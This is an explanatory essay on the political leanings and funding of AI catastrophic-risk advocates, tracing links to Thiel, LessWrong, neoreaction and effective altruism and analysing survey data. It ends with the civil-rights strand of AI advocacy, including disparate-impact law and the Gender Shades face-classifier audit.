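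Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, began funding the institute in 2005. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*, Thiel, the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006. It grew into a meeting place for futurists, transhumanists, Extropians and AI researchers. Yudkowsky, the founder of the AI risk movement, also influenced Thiel's early investments in AI. He helped DeepMind, later part of Google, reach Thiel, and so helped finance a company he would later want to stop.

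The institute kept the Extropians' preference for private action. It planned for a few gifted, donor-funded researchers to work out how to make AI safe before anyone built a dangerous system. The plan gave governments no role. That would suit a libertarian, but it would equally suit a tiny organization that no government was listening to, so the plan is weak evidence of ideology.

Thiel's money mattered more for its timing than its size. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, puts the Thiel Foundation's lifetime giving at $1,627,000 and lists it as a past donor. That is less than half of the $3.4 million MIRI raised in one fundraiser in December 2025. Donors who made their fortunes in cryptocurrency have given more. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has given $5.4 million, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists two anonymous Ethereum investors among its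 largest donors.

### LessWrong and the norm against party politics

Yudkowsky next set out to teach people to reason better, partly because he thought poor reasoning kept them from taking AI risk seriously. He wrote alongside Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias and then moved his essays to LessWrong. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the formation of the modern rationalist community to these years, 2006 to 2009.

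In one of the best-known essays, *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), Yudkowsky advised writers to keep current party politics out of discussions about reasoning, though he did not ask readers to give up their political opinions. He thought people treat political arguments as soldiers, defending even the bad ones on their own side because criticizing them feels like helping the enemy. He therefore wanted writers to explain logical errors with examples that wouldn't start a fight between Democrats and Republicans.

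LessWrong adopted the advice as a norm, breaking with the Extropians, who had put their political philosophy in their founding document. A socialist could join LessWrong without first accepting the free market. The norm also had drawbacks. It probably left many rationalists with little practice in ordinary politics, which they needed when they began to ask for laws. It also made the site slow to reject people for their political views alone.

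### Neoreaction

Some of those people were neoreactionaries, members of an anti-democratic movement that took shape on blogs in the late 2000s. Its best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who published as "Mencius Moldbug" from 2007. He wants to replace elected government with a single ruler, modeled on a company's chief executive. Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias in its early years. In 2010 he publicly debated Hanson about the latter's proposal that voters should choose a country's goals and betting markets should choose its policies.

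The most direct tie to the Singularity Institute was Michael Anissimov, its former media director, who later started a neoreactionary blog called More Right. Thiel is another link, because his venture capital firm invested in Yarvin's software company. In 2009, Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. More had also hoped to leave democracy behind, but unlike Yarvin, who wants a single ruler, he wanted to spread power among many people.

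In LessWrong's reader surveys from the early and mid-2010s, no more than a few percent of respondents identified as neoreactionaries. The surveys did not measure influence, and a few prolific writers may have made the movement look larger than it was.

Leading rationalists publicly rejected neoreaction. After the news site TechCrunch linked the two groups in 2013, Yudkowsky replied that More Right was not an offshoot of LessWrong and that his community was explicitly on the side of the Enlightenment. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and the most widely read rationalist blogger, summarized the neoreactionary case at length that year and then published an even longer rebuttal, *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*. In it he checked the movement's historical claims, such as that monarchies were more stable and peaceful than democracies, and found most of them false. Critics of the rationalists object that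 such a long and courteous hearing also brought neoreaction new readers, which may be true even though the community rebutted the movement's politics rather than adopting them.

### Effective altruism and its money

Effective altruism had different origins. Its founders were mainly Oxford philosophers and American charity analysts who wanted to know which donations saved the most lives, and its early causes were malaria nets and deworming. Holden Karnofsky, one of those analysts and later head of the funder Open Philanthropy, examined the Singularity Institute in 2012 and declined to recommend it to donors. Relations improved while Luke Muehlhauser was the institute's executive director, from 2011 to 2015. Thiel, the institute's old patron, spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, according to *Thiel on AI and racing with China*.

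The movement adopted the rationalists' concern about AI and their habit of multiplying probabilities by stakes, but it did not rely on spontaneous order. A large effective altruist funder employs analysts to compare causes and decide where money will do the most good. This is closer to expert planning, which More distrusted, than to a market. Libertarians need not object, since the donors give voluntarily, but the approach differs from their usual way of thinking.

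Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, became the main funder. It has given MIRI $15.9 million, nearly ten times Thiel's total. Early in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz himself gave another $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz gives heavily to Democrats and Thiel to Republicans, so inferring the movement's politics from its donors would have led to opposite conclusions in 2006 and 2026.

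Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that effective altruists make up only a small part of global health work but dominate AI safety, partly because they took it up early. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers in the field often train in programs funded by the same donors, publish on LessWrong and hire people they already know. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares academics' old suspicion of the field to people's suspicion of religious recruiters.

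Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied AI safety as an "epistemic culture", meaning the shared practices by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they analyzed four places where the culture forms: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one, and that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other.

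A student might join a campus group, read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, take career advice from an effective altruist organization and go to work at an AI company, while following new research on the same forums where they were first persuaded. By then, many of the people who could check their beliefs would have taken the same path. Ahmed and colleagues argue that as members spread into companies, universities and government, they bring the community's moral convictions as well as its technical claims.

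The study interprets what the community publishes and does, and it can't show how far any belief is based on good evidence and how far on friendship and funding. The researchers chose not to examine rival communities in depth, so they also can't show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics, a field that Ahmed knows from earlier work at the AI Now Institute. They list effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk as the ideas on which AI safety is based, but they don't list libertarianism.

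### Thiel turns against the field

Thiel and Yudkowsky disagree about AI despite their shared origins. They moved in the same circles, Thiel funded Yudkowsky's work, and both still claim the classical liberal tradition. But in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, Thiel cast Yudkowsky as an agent of the Antichrist, the false savior of Christian prophecy.

Thiel's disillusionment had been building for about a decade. In an Oxford Union talk transcribed in *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he recalled that the Singularity Institute had been utopian and eager for progress twenty years earlier. By 2015 its members no longer seemed to him to be pushing AI forward, and he felt the group had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite". He saw confirmation in Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, which argued that humanity would not solve the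 alignment problem and announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy.

Thiel's own recollection suggests the change was smaller than he makes it sound. He says that people in the early 2000s thought a machine smarter than any human was "kind of dangerous", and believed they would have to work hard to make it friendly. The institute he funded was therefore already worried, and over the next fifteen years it lost confidence that the work would succeed.

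Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that Thiel called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. Reason, a libertarian magazine, found the lectures surprisingly libertarian. Thiel described himself as a "humble classical liberal" and worried about tax treaties, financial surveillance and any state that nobody could escape. But he is an inconsistent advocate of limited government, since he also mocked "lame libertarian abstractions" and praised the Cold War CIA for acting outside the State Department's control.

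The Effective Altruism Forum post *EA as Antichrist* restates his argument without the theology. In this version, would-be tyrants often win power by exaggerating a threat and promising protection from it. Catastrophic-risk advocates exaggerate the threat from AI and want governments to slow it down. Yet AI is the only technology now advancing quickly, and without growth people fight over a fixed stock of wealth, which leads to autocracy. On this view, people should therefore accept more risk from new technology in exchange for more growth.

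Much of this depends on how powerful AI will be. Thiel guessed that it would matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s, while Yudkowsky expects something that could kill everyone. If Thiel is right, emergency powers would not be worth granting, even in the view of people who dislike his politics. If Yudkowsky is right, the test for spotting a tyrant fails because the danger is real. Thiel's estimate also creates a problem for his own argument, which needs AI to be modest enough to be safe but important enough that stopping it would ruin the economy. He could answer that even a modest source of growth is valuable when nothing else is growing, but he has said he is unsure that AI is enough to end the stagnation.

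Thiel's biblical evidence is also open to dispute. He treats "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, as the Antichrist's slogan. *EA as Antichrist* notes that readers usually take the verse as a warning about people who wrongly believe that all is well. On that reading, the people promising peace and safety are those who dismiss the danger.

Yudkowsky's proposed treaty would need inspectors and enforcement in every country with advanced chips, and a body with those powers could abuse them. This objection is stronger than the one from scripture, and any libertarian could raise it. The danger of abuse remains however large the AI risk is, so the two have to be weighed against each other.

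Thiel's financial interests make him a complicated test case. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, notes that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who would regulate his investments. Thiel invested early in DeepMind and OpenAI, and Palantir sells surveillance technology. Lichtenberg does not think this makes the theology insincere, and Thiel has not always argued for his financial interests. In an August 2024 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he found the frightening account of AI more compelling than its rivals and said that effective altruists were "winning the arguments". *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* describes a much earlier event where an audience member asked whether he shared Elon Musk's fear of AI. He compared AI's arrival to aliens landing and thought it was very distant.

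Thiel has continued the campaign, with lectures in Rome in March 2026 and a second essay on the Antichrist, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things that July. In the lectures he attacked AI safety researchers and other regulators. Lichtenberg attributes this attack to the essay, but there Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe write mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and the theologian Hans Küng. They mention AI once, in a list of dangers that young people understand and fear, and they name no AI researcher.

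A debate in January 2026 offers a second test, with less money at stake. The speakers were four veterans of the Extropians' list: More, Yudkowsky, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), which sides with the transhumanists, reports that Yudkowsky again called for a treaty backed by the threat of bombing data centers. The other three stressed the danger of not building AI, and More said that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AI could help. All three wanted many imperfect safeguards that would back one another up instead of a ban. The debate shows that people from the same list could come to support opposite policies, though four speakers, whom the organizers presumably chose because they would disagree, can't show how most former Extropians think.

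### From distrust of government to calls for regulation

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already identified the source of the disagreement in 2008, in a long exchange on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that one AI might improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected progress to come in many small pieces spread across many firms, so that no single system could seize control. If Hanson is right, competition, property law and insurance have time to deal with bad machines as they appear, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, there is no chance to recover from the first serious failure. Both men admired markets and had shared a mailing list and a blog, but this disagreement about speed was enough to lead them to different views of what markets could handle.

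More's case for freedom relied on trial and error. In 1998 he recommended running many social experiments at once, because people can copy the ones that work and drop the ones that fail. Catastrophic-risk advocates can reply, as they would to Andreessen's example of fire, that a failure of advanced AI might leave nobody to learn from it. Someone who accepts this reply can still favor experiments in almost everything else.

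Bostrom made a general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or gray, but one might be black. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He argued that a world of independent states with ordinary policing would probably not survive drawing one. He considered much stronger surveillance and global governance as remedies, and acknowledged that both could serve a tyrant. That essay probably explains why Thiel put Bostrom among the legionnaires.

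MIRI also turned toward government because its private plan failed. It could leave governments alone as long as it hoped to solve the alignment problem itself. Once it concluded that the research would not be finished in time, the only remaining way to prevent a disaster was to stop anyone from building the dangerous system, which a nonprofit has no power to do. In 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research.

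Voluntary restraint looked inadequate because companies were racing one another. Suppose five firms could each build a dangerous AI, and each would rather wait if the others did. A firm that waits alone loses customers and staff, and the danger remains because the other four continue. Every firm may keep going while wishing that all would stop. In *The Atlantic*, Yudkowsky called for an international treaty "reining in all the companies simultaneously", which would mean that no firm had to stop alone. Many libertarians accept enforceable rules for problems of this kind, such as overfishing in a shared sea. Others would point out that governments also race one another, and that a treaty only moves the problem from companies to governments.

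These arguments explain how a convinced libertarian could come to ask for a treaty. They probably explain only a small part of the field's present politics, because most of its members were never libertarians. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Few of those applicants are likely to have read the Extropians' list. Surveys of effective altruists, the field's largest source of recruits, find far more people on the left than libertarians.

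## What surveys say about the politics of catastrophic-risk advocates

Effective altruists and rationalists often survey themselves, and these surveys are the best available guide to how catastrophic-risk advocates describe their own politics. They cover four overlapping groups: effective altruists, alignment researchers, LessWrong users, and readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Pollsters cannot draw a random sample of everyone who fears an AI catastrophe, because no list of those people exists.

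Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to effective altruism, runs the EA Survey. Sleegers and Moss, two of its researchers, describe one round in *EA Survey 2022*. AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, ran separate surveys of alignment researchers and effective altruists in early 2024. An organizer of rationalist meetups revived LessWrong's reader census with *2022 Survey Results* and has continued it since. Alexander surveys his readers and published a recent round as *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025).

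| Survey | People | How they were reached | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey, 2022 | 3,567 | Volunteers from the movement | 77% left-leaning, 3% right-leaning |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 2,078 | Volunteers from the movement | 70% left-leaning, 11.9% center, 7.3% libertarian, 4.5% right-leaning |
| AE Studio, alignment researchers, 2024 | About 125 | Posts on two forums | 55% progressive, 4 conservatives |
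| AE Studio, effective altruists, 2024 | About 250 | Posts on two forums | 80% progressive, 2 conservatives |
| LessWrong census, 2022 | 186 | Mainly LessWrong | 34% libertarian, 27% liberal, 16% social democrat |
| LessWrong census, 2023 | 558 | Mainly LessWrong | 32% liberal, 25% libertarian, 22% social democrat |
| LessWrong census, 2024 | 279 | Mainly LessWrong | 36% liberal, 27.5% libertarian, 18% social democrat |
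| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | 5,975 | Email to the blog's subscribers | 65% Democratic, 10% Republican |

### Effective altruists

Effective altruists are much further left than Americans in general. YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* (2024) asked 3,288 American adults to place themselves on a scale from far left to far right. About 26 percent chose a position left of center and 34 percent chose one right of center. An earlier YouGov poll, *Political Ideology* (2024), used different labels and found a similar share, 27 percent, who were "liberal" or "very liberal." The comparison is rough because the EA Survey is international, but the gap of more than 40 points in the share left of center is too large for that to explain.

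Between 2022 and 2024, the left-leaning share of EA Survey respondents fell by about seven percentage points, and the number of respondents fell by more than 40 percent. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that many leftists had quit over the movement's recent scandals. In reply, the survey team used logins and email addresses to check which 2022 respondents had answered again in 2024. About three quarters had not, either because they had left the movement or because they had skipped the survey. The rate was similar for the left (77 percent), the center-left (73 percent) and the center (74 percent). It was slightly higher for people on the right and center-right, but there were fewer than 80 of them in the 2022 group.

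Many of those who reappeared had moved toward the center. Of 228 people who called themselves "left" in 2022, 68 percent gave the same answer in 2024 and 27 percent had switched to "center-left". The left-leaning total includes both labels, so that switch didn't change it. Among repeat respondents the total fell mainly because 32 of the 292 people on the center-left moved to the center, while only two of the 54 centrists moved to the left. The answers can't show whether these people changed their opinions or only their preferred label.

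People disagree about what effective altruists mean by "left". One commenter on *EA Survey 2022* called the leftward skew an artifact, arguing that educated professionals in cities call themselves "left" or "center-left" to show which group they belong to. The commenter described the movement's real ideology as technocratic liberalism, which would suit a centrist Democrat or an old-fashioned moderate Republican. Another commenter asked why, in that case, so many choose "left" when "center-left" is available. The objection has some force, but the later switch from "left" to "center-left" suggests that many people are not strongly attached to the "left" label.

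A third commenter, who described himself as center-right and libertarian, thought the movement was failing to recruit or keep conservatives. The survey team instead pointed to awareness, since about twice as many Democrats as Republicans have heard of effective altruism. That difference can explain only part of the imbalance, because on its own it would give the movement roughly two left-leaning members for each right-leaning one, and in 2024 there were more than fifteen.

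A more serious problem with these figures is that many effective altruists do not work on AI, so a survey of them partly measures the views of people who support other causes, such as malaria charities. The effective altruists AE Studio surveyed rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, although most still called AI risk "somewhat promising". They wrongly predicted that the movement as a whole would put AI first. Under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the post that reports these results, AE Studio defended a mismatch with the EA Survey's 2020 figures on priorities. It said that it had asked how promising each cause was, which let people rate all of them highly, while the EA Survey had asked how much each cause should receive.

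### Alignment researchers

AE Studio's sample of alignment researchers is closer to catastrophic-risk advocates, and 18 percent of the researchers said they led or helped lead an alignment organization. AE Studio asked effective altruists to take part only if they did no technical alignment work, so the difference between 55 and 80 percent progressive is between people who do this research and other members of a movement that many of them belong to.

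With samples this small, chance could account for some of the gap. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the 95 percent sampling error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That is about 9 points for 55 percent of 125 people and about 5 points for 80 percent of 250 people. The error on the difference is about 10 points, because the squares of independent errors add. The 25-point gap could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 35 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

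The formula assumes random samples, but these people volunteered. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them with posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. Suppose that 80 percent of alignment researchers are progressive, the same share as among the effective altruists. For the survey to show 55 percent, the other researchers would have to be more than three times as likely as progressives to respond. If the true share is 70 percent, they would have to be about twice as likely. That is a strong bias, but it is possible, because LessWrong has many libertarian readers and some alignment researchers at universities may never visit it.

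Gender can't explain much of the gap either. About 84 percent of the alignment researchers were men, compared with 60 percent of the effective altruists, and women in many countries lean further left than men. Gender would have the largest effect if everyone who is not a man were progressive and men had the same politics in both groups. Two thirds of the men would then have to be progressive to produce 80 percent among effective altruists, and the same rates would give 72 percent among alignment researchers. Gender therefore accounts for at most 8 of the 25 points.

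AE Studio also gave both groups a questionnaire on moral values, which it scored on three scales. Traditionalism covers respect for authority and custom, compassion covers care for the vulnerable, and liberty covers individual freedom, suspicion of government control and the right to personal wealth. Both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, where effective altruists scored higher than alignment researchers. Liberty scores in both groups were spread around the middle of the scale, with alignment researchers leaning slightly high and effective altruists slightly low.

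Alignment researchers thus show a mild libertarian tendency, but roughly two thirds of those surveyed also favored pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio trained a simple statistical model to predict who would favor this from their personality and values, and the liberty score was the most useful predictor. This result doesn't show the direction of the effect, though presumably people who valued liberty most were the least keen on a pause. The question did not specify who would impose one. Someone who would welcome an agreement among companies might still object to a government order, and AE Studio suggested asking about that in a later survey.

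### LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten

The libertarian label fits LessWrong best. Libertarians were the largest group in its 2022 census, with 56 of the 165 people who answered the question, ahead of 45 liberals. Liberals led a year later. The organizer blamed the 2022 result on a mistake in the form that let people write in their own answers under "Other", which he thought had drawn votes away from "liberal". That can't account for the whole lead, because only ten people ended up under "Other", and libertarians would still have led by 56 to 55 if all ten had been liberals. Chance is a better explanation, since an 11-person lead in a sample that small could easily disappear if the census were repeated.

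The libertarians' lead also depended on the form splitting the left into several labels while giving libertarians only one. Liberals, social democrats and socialists together outnumbered libertarians, making up 50 percent of respondents in 2022, 61 percent in 2023 and 57 percent in 2024.

Their other answers in 2022 suggest what the labels meant in practice. On scales from 1 to 5, *2022 Survey Results* gives averages of 4.2 for abortion rights, 4.1 for open immigration and 3.7 for a basic income, but 2.7 for higher taxes and 2.8 for a higher minimum wage. Of those who named an American party, 36 chose the Democrats and one the Libertarians. These views resemble those of the technology founders whom Malhotra called "liberal-tarians", except that the founders were keener on taxing the rich.

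In the 2024 census, the largest share of respondents, 22 percent, said communists were the political group they found hardest to empathize with, while 10 percent chose conservatives and 2 percent chose libertarians. About 61 percent wanted political power to be more dispersed, and 8 percent wanted it more centralized. Even users who don't call themselves libertarians are mostly comfortable with libertarian ideas, which may explain why visitors think the site is libertarian. Neoreactionaries, who worried the site's critics in the 2010s, have nearly vanished from the census, with three people choosing "reactionary".

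LessWrong users are an imperfect stand-in for catastrophic-risk advocates too. When a survey asked them in 2024 whether they belonged to the AI alignment community, 24 percent said yes, 29 percent said "sorta" and 47 percent said no. The next round, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), explicitly invited people who considered themselves only "rationalist adjacent".

The reader survey of the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) has far more respondents and an even looser connection to AI risk. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares its results with those of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Among ACX readers, 65 percent were Democrats and 10 percent were Republicans, compared with 28 and 26 percent in the General Social Survey. An AI tool wrote most of the code for the comparison, so small differences deserve little trust, but the party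 gap is large. Only 43 percent of ACX readers said they were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, and 35 percent had little or no worry.

Some of his readers' answers surprised Alexander. The comments under his posts on crime had seemed to him full of people demanding harsher punishment, but 86 percent of readers wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offense. The most active members of an online community may not represent the rest, so a journalist who relies on the comments on a rationalist blog could misjudge its readers' opinions.

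Some rationalists believe their community has drifted right in recent years, and surveys show small signs of this. The share of Astral Codex Ten readers with a favorable opinion of Donald Trump rose from 4.3 to 7.4 percent in the year to 2025, according to *ACX Survey Results 2025*. Sampling error can't account for the rise, because *ACX Survey Results 2024* had 5,981 respondents and the 2025 survey had about as many. On LessWrong, the share of self-described conservatives rose from 2 percent in 2023 to 5 percent in 2024, but that is a difference of a few people and may be noise. The right remains a small minority in both places.

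### How the libertarian share compares with the public's

In 2014, the Pew Research Center found that 11 percent of American adults both called themselves libertarian and knew what the word meant. The 7.3 percent in the EA Survey is lower. The libertarian share of effective altruists was higher in the movement's early years but has been roughly flat for several years. On LessWrong, the share is 27.5 percent, two and a half times Pew's figure. Among Astral Codex Ten readers who identify as effective altruists, it was 15 percent in 2024. Libertarians are therefore more common in groups closer to the rationalists, which fits the history of the Extropians' mailing list and the blogs that followed it.

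Part of the difference probably comes from how the surveys ask the question. The EA Survey offers "libertarian" as an alternative to a position on the left-right scale, while the LessWrong census offers a list of ideologies with no scale. A person who likes free markets, supports open immigration and votes for Democrats could choose "center-left" in the first and "libertarian" in the second. Pew asked about the label by itself, so respondents could accept it without giving up another. A group's libertarian share can therefore vary a good deal between surveys even if its members' views are the same.

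Libertarians are a minority in these surveys however the question is worded, so the surveys contradict the claim that most catastrophic-risk advocates describe themselves as libertarians. There is decent support for the weaker claim that libertarians are overrepresented among rationalists and perhaps among alignment researchers.

### Gender and race

All four groups are mostly male. Effective altruists come closest to balance, with men making up 60 percent of AE Studio's sample and 69 percent of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey. Women made up 26 percent of the EA Survey's respondents, down three points from 2022, although they are more common among people who joined the movement recently than among those who joined early. Among AE Studio's alignment researchers, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. In LessWrong's 2024 survey, 92 percent of respondents were male at birth and 81 percent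 were cisgender men. Among Astral Codex Ten readers, 88 percent were male.

Respondents are also mostly white: 75 percent in the EA Survey, 78 percent on LessWrong (counting only non-Hispanic whites) and 87 percent at Astral Codex Ten. American racial categories don't fit the whole group well, since about half of LessWrong's respondents live outside the United States. Even so, very few respondents were black. The share was 1.5 percent on LessWrong in 2024 and 0.6 percent at Astral Codex Ten, compared with 17.6 percent in the General Social Survey. That survey's figures are probably unweighted, since 55 percent of its respondents were women, so the true share of black Americans is somewhat lower.

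Who does the research may affect what it is about. The women in AE Studio's sample were more likely than the men to want alignment to draw on other disciplines, and slightly less likely to see it as controlling AI instead of coexisting with it. The sample included few women, so these differences are tentative. The field's demographics also differ from what its politics might suggest, since a group can vote overwhelmingly for the American left and include very few of the people whose rights the civil-rights strand of AI advocacy exists to defend.

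### Who is missing

AE Studio's survey results don't show whether safety researchers at large AI companies such as Anthropic have the same politics as those at small nonprofits. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered the survey, but AE Studio listed respondents' employers without saying how many worked at each. Google DeepMind and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, are not on the list, though respondents could decline to name their employer.

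The political views of policy workers matter more, because they draft the bills and meet the legislators. AE Studio aimed its alignment survey at technical researchers. The EA Survey reaches people in government and policy, who made up about 13 percent of its most engaged respondents in 2024, but its published political results do not report their answers separately. Policy workers might be more moderate than their colleagues, since people who lobby both parties have reason to avoid a strong label, or they might be the most committed Democrats in the movement.

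Surveys also count every respondent equally, so Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of the field, would be one respondent among 2,078. Surveys can therefore measure what most members believe, but not whose beliefs determine what gets funded.

The samples leave out many people who came to worry about AI by other routes, such as university computer scientists who signed the 2023 statement on extinction without reading LessWrong. They are also quickly becoming outdated, since AE Studio collected its answers in early 2024 and many newcomers have joined the field since then. No comparable group of AI ethics researchers or civil-rights advocates was asked the same questions, so the surveys can show that catastrophic-risk advocates lean left of the public, but not whether they are to the right of their critics.

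## The civil-rights strand of AI advocacy

There are no comparable surveys of people who campaign against biased AI, so the evidence about their politics comes from their ideas, their organizations and the laws they ask for. Their central idea is that a rule can discriminate even when it treats everyone alike. American courts accepted this decades before employers used software to choose staff.

### Disparate impact

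In the 1960s Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements applied to everyone, but they kept out a much larger share of Black workers than of white ones, and the company couldn't show that they predicted job performance. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that the company had violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and proving it doesn't require showing a prejudiced motive. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

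Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a Courthouse News report, describes how disparate-impact cases against employers have traditionally worked. Plaintiffs must show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but still loses if the plaintiffs can point to an alternative that discriminates less.

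Regulators and employers have long used the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978, to detect disparities. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group and treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination.

Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply to a company, and its screening software selects 120 men and 40 women for interviews. The selection rate is 30 percent for men and 20 percent for women, a ratio of 0.67. The software fails the four-fifths test, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8, and would have needed to select 48 women to pass. If it had chosen without regard to sex, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. With 20 male and 10 female applicants, the same rates would mean selecting six men and two women, and selecting one more woman would close the gap completely. Courts therefore look at statistical significance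 as well as the ratio.

Suppose the software marks people down for gaps in their employment, which women have more often because they care for children. The company would have to show that such gaps predict poor work. If a version that ignored the gaps passed 112 men and 48 women, the ratio would rise to 0.86. If the people that version chose did the job equally well, the company would lose the case.

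This doctrine suits software better than a law against deliberate discrimination does, because a program has no motives and its makers may never have thought about women. A program can also discriminate without being given an applicant's sex or race, because employment gaps, postal codes and school names are partly correlated with them.

### The 2014 principles

Fourteen national organizations applied this reasoning to data and software in February 2014, during a 90-day White House review of "big data", the collection and analysis of personal information on a very large scale. They included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP, the National Urban League and the racial-justice group Color of Change. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), this was the first time national civil-rights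 organizations had spoken publicly about what big data meant for communities of color, women and other disadvantaged groups.

The coalition's *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data* (2014) set out five aims: to stop high-tech profiling, ensure fairness in automated decisions, preserve constitutional protections, give people more control over their personal information, and protect them from inaccurate data. The coalition followed the logic of *Griggs* in wanting automated systems judged by their "impact on real people", and it warned that a system blind to existing disparities can easily reinforce them. It directly rejected the view that a process is fair as long as it ignores race.

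Libertarians could have made many of the coalition's other demands. The coalition wanted search warrants and independent oversight of the police, limits on government databases, and no disclosure of private information to the government without a judge's involvement. Unlike libertarians, it based these demands on the argument that police and officials already subject minorities to disproportionate scrutiny.

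That October, the Leadership Conference and two research organizations hosted a meeting in Washington of civil-rights groups, companies, officials and researchers. Data & Society's *Data & Civil Rights* (2014) describes it as the first in an annual series. The same week, New America published *Data and Discrimination* (2014), a collection of essays by eleven researchers on how automated systems might worsen inequality. The campaigners had a legal theory and some worrying examples, but still few measurements of commercial AI products.

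### *Gender Shades*

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, produced the best-known measurements after face-detection software had trouble with her own face. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three programs that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. One was Microsoft's, and Timnit Gebru worked in the company's research division at the time.

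Researchers usually tested such programs on collections of mostly light-skinned faces. In one US government collection, 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. The three darkest types counted as "darker". The table shows each program's error rate in spring 2017.

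| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A company could truthfully have advertised accuracy of about 90 percent. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the people in the photographs but accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the mistakes, depending on the program.

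The African portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones, which might have caused the difference. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and included people of many skin types. Error rates for darker women there still ranged from 23.8 to 36.0 percent, and Microsoft's program made no mistakes on anyone else. They did not conclude that skin color alone was responsible. The programs' makers may have trained them on too few people with certain facial shapes, or too few who presented themselves as men or women in certain ways.

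*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from identifying a suspect, so it couldn't show that police face recognition was biased. Evidence on that came in 2019, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. Many produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, though the differences were small among the most accurate algorithms.

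In *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions of their products within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered, and both still made far more mistakes on faces other than those of white men. Publicity is therefore a likely cause of the improvement, though a comparison of five companies can't prove it.

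According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 the major companies the project had tested made commitments of varying strength to stop selling face recognition to the police. IBM left the business, and Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender classifier. The audit was first used to call for more accurate products, but it also helped persuade some companies to abandon them.

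### Gebru's departure from Google

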